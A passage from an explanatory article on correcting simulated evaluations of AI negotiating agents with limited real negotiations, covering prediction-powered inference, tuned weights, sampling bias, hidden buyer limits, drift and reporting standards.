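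Statisticians call the simulated score a *control variate*, a quantity that is easy to compute and varies with the real score, so it can account for some of the real score's random variation. Survey researchers have long used a similar correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalized it to any machine-learning system whose predictions are plentiful but possibly biased. The method's confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, provided that the real and simulated cases come from the same population and that the predictor was not built using the real cases that correct it.

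### When simulation makes the estimate worse

A valid interval can still be a wide one. If real and simulated scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores, only if ρ is above 0.5. In the example, ρ is about 0.65. If it were 0.3, each twin would add more random variation than it removed, and the corrected interval would be wider than the one from the real negotiations alone.

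Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

corrected score = real mean + λ × (mean of all simulations − mean of the twins)

Suppose the 60 real negotiations average 0.48 and their twins 0.57. The twins score 0.01 below the full simulated set, which suggests that the 60 situations were slightly harder than usual. With λ = 1, the evaluator adds the whole 0.01 and gets 0.49, as before. With λ = 0, the simulations have no effect. The most precise estimate comes from

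λ = Cov(real, twin) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(simulated) ]

where n is the number of real negotiations and N the number of simulated ones. In the example λ is about 0.63, the score is 0.486, and the interval shrinks to 0.058 either side. The half-widths for other correlations are below.

| Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real negotiations alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
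| 0 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| 0.65 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 0.90 | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

With large samples, the tuned correction is never worse than using real data alone, but with only ten or twenty pairs, the estimate of λ, the weight on the simulated scores, is unreliable. *PPI++* and *Sim2Val* (2025), which combines real tests with cheaper surrogate ones, both show that the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real scores. With unlimited simulation, the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times the variance from real data alone.

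A correlation of 0.9 is probably out of reach for bargaining. In the earlier variance example, chance within a situation limited the correlation between two policies' scores to 0.7. The same limit applies to the correlation between real results and a perfect simulator's, because the same buyer might bargain differently on another day. Running each twin ten times and averaging its scores would raise the correlation to about 0.82, but would take some extra computing.

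The twin also leaves out anything the evaluator doesn't know about the buyer. Hut and Masoero (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* that even a perfect simulator will miss the effects of a customer's mood or current intentions if the customer's profile doesn't record them.

### How much real data such corrections save

The closest published equivalent comes from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues drew a large set of test situations, rebuilt them all in a physics simulator, and ran a random selection on a real robot. The simulations reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, close to the 28 per cent in the example (60 negotiations instead of 83). In one case, the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

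Other researchers have used the correction with simulated people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it, with the tuned weight, to survey answers written by language models. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) finds that predictions generally added more to the effective sample size for health outcomes than for political and social attitudes, which are harder to predict from a person's demographic details. A buyer's patience may be just as hard to predict.

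Hut and Masoero of Amazon simulated 67 past marketing experiments, using 1,000 twins of real customers for each. The simulator greatly exaggerated the effects. It predicted their direction correctly 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 57 per cent of the time, and two runs of the same real experiment would agree only 69 per cent of the time. Hut and Masoero then had the simulator predict what customers had done before each experiment, and used its errors to rescale its forecasts. On 16 experiments this cut the squared error about 77-fold. Most of the real effects were small, so any method that shrank the forecasts would have cut the error a lot. The 77-fold cut is therefore not evidence that the simulator can pick the better advertisement.

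An evaluator might also use a language model to look for lies in negotiation transcripts, and the model's grades need correcting too. Suppose the model flags 10 per cent of transcripts, and people who check a sample find that it catches 80 per cent of real lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest transcripts. The corrected estimate of the share that contain lies is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this kind of correction with having people grade the same number of test transcripts and finds it more precise only under some conditions. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects model judges of search results and tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live experiment.

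No published study appears to have applied the correction to an AI negotiator, so how many real negotiations it would save is unknown.

### Choosing the real cases

The correction is wrong if the real cases are unrepresentative, and the calculated interval doesn't show the error. Suppose 80 per cent of buyers are patient and score 0.05 below their twins, while 20 per cent are impatient and score 0.25 below. The average difference across all buyers is −0.09. If only 3 of the 60 buyers in the pilot are impatient, perhaps because impatient people don't sign up for studies, the average difference in the pilot is about −0.06 and the corrected score is about 0.52.

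An evaluator who knows each buyer's type can average the differences within each type and weight those averages by the true 80/20 proportions. This removes the bias, but the estimate then depends heavily on three negotiations, and its interval widens to about ±0.078, slightly wider than the interval from 60 representative real negotiations without any simulation. Recruiting 12 impatient buyers from the start is better.

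Often the evaluator can't sort buyers so neatly. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard corrected intervals often missed the true value when the human raters were a biased sample or dropped out. It proposes reweighting the participants with one model and predicting ratings with another, which works if either model is good enough. This method still assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in the study and in real use, but a buyer bargaining with her own money may not behave like a study participant with the same age and shopping history.

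A buyer who walks away from a negotiation still counts as part of the study, and excluding her will make a rude AI negotiator look better. If someone refuses to deal with an AI at all, the case is missing data if the seller could have sold to them another way, and a failure otherwise.

Two other habits make the correction misleading. An evaluator who adjusts the simulated buyers until they match the 60 real ones will find small differences on those 60 and larger ones elsewhere. The evaluator can avoid this by adjusting the simulator on half of the real cases, measuring the differences on the other half, and then swapping the halves. Choosing each new real case based on earlier results also breaks the simple formula, which assumes the evaluator fixed the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a version for rankings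 in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

### When the buyer's limit is secret

The surplus share is easy to calculate when paid participants have assigned limits, but real buyers keep their limits secret. If a buyer pays $80 for the camera and her limit was $100, the seller's share is 0.5. An evaluator who guesses a limit of $90 will record 0.67, and one who guesses $110 will record 0.4.

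Transcripts are a poor guide to a negotiator's reservation value. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), language models that had just negotiated misjudged their partner's reservation value by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Models that had only read a transcript were about as good at identifying the partner's top priority as models that had taken part. The models were also almost as confident when they got that priority wrong as when they got it right, so discarding the less confident answers wouldn't help much.

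The evaluator can avoid guessing the buyer's limit by scoring dollars above the seller's own limit, which she knows. The $80 sale scores $20 whatever the buyer would have paid, and a failed negotiation scores 0 whether or not a deal was possible. The twins still need invented limits, but any error from unrealistic ones appears in the real-minus-simulated difference, and the correction removes it. However, a delegate who happens to meet richer buyers will score higher, so an evaluator comparing two delegates should assign buyers to them at random.

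*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) tests simulated customers against 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Of those conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Because payments are directly observable, a firm could use such records to correct its simulated deal rate without knowing any customer's limit.

### When the buyers or the delegate change

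If the delegate always drops its price after a buyer mentions another listing, real buyers will learn this and tell each other. A correction measured in the first month will then be too small by the sixth. Buyers' own agents could learn faster, and the opponent simulation that Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their negotiator would work just as well against a popular delegate.

People may also respond to a new policy in ways the simulator does not model. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers trained an assistant on simulated users who became impatient according to a simple rule. Real participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the rule did not cover. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough.

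Repeating the 60 negotiations later is a weak test for such drift. If the average difference moves from −0.09 to −0.15, the change of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.046. Detecting a change of that size four times in five would take roughly 270 pairs in each period. An evaluator can learn more by letting the same participants bargain with the delegate five times, showing them transcripts of earlier sales, and comparing their first and fifth negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes the human part of the MIT competition, in which people could play repeatedly but faced a different agent each time. That design suits ranking agents, but evaluators can't use it to tell whether people learn one agent's habits. At the time of writing, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, and the organizers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent.

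A correction also applies only to the version of the delegate it was measured on. Suppose an updated delegate scores 0.64 in simulation, and the evaluator reuses the old difference of −0.09 to predict a real score of 0.55. If the improvement came from ultimatums that simulated buyers tolerate but people don't, the new difference might be −0.20 and the real score 0.44.

After a small update, the evaluator can run the new delegate in the 60 matched situations. If its offers and messages barely change, the old correction is probably still usable. If they change more, the new version needs its own real negotiations, which a firm can get by sending a random tenth of its buyers to the new delegate while the old one handles the rest. Detecting a gap of 0.04 this way would take about 880 real negotiations per delegate, or roughly 500 with the tuned correction and ample simulation. A principal who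 rents the model can also run a fixed set of simulated situations every week to check whether the provider has changed it.

### What to publish with the score

Anyone who reads "0.49" needs to know which delegate earned it and against whom. The human check matters most when the simulators all agree. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of biases that user simulators share, stresses that evaluators must test any correction of simulated estimates against human evidence as well. In practice, they can set aside some real negotiations and see whether the corrected score predicts their average. A complete entry for the delegate in the example might look like this:

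| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Model and version, full prompt, tools, memory and temperature, with the dates of the test |
| Counterpart population and weights | 80 per cent patient and 20 per cent impatient buyers, estimated from 200 past sales, with a separate score for each type |
| Scoring rule | Surplus share, with no deal counted as 0; losing deals and false statements reported separately |
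| Interval | 0.49 ± 0.065 after correction; 0.58 in simulation alone |
| Held-out result | Lead over an untuned reference delegate: 0.12 with the simulators used in development, 0.10 with three unfamiliar families |
| Human check | 60 randomly chosen pairs, average difference −0.09, correlation 0.65; 20 further negotiations set aside to test the correction |
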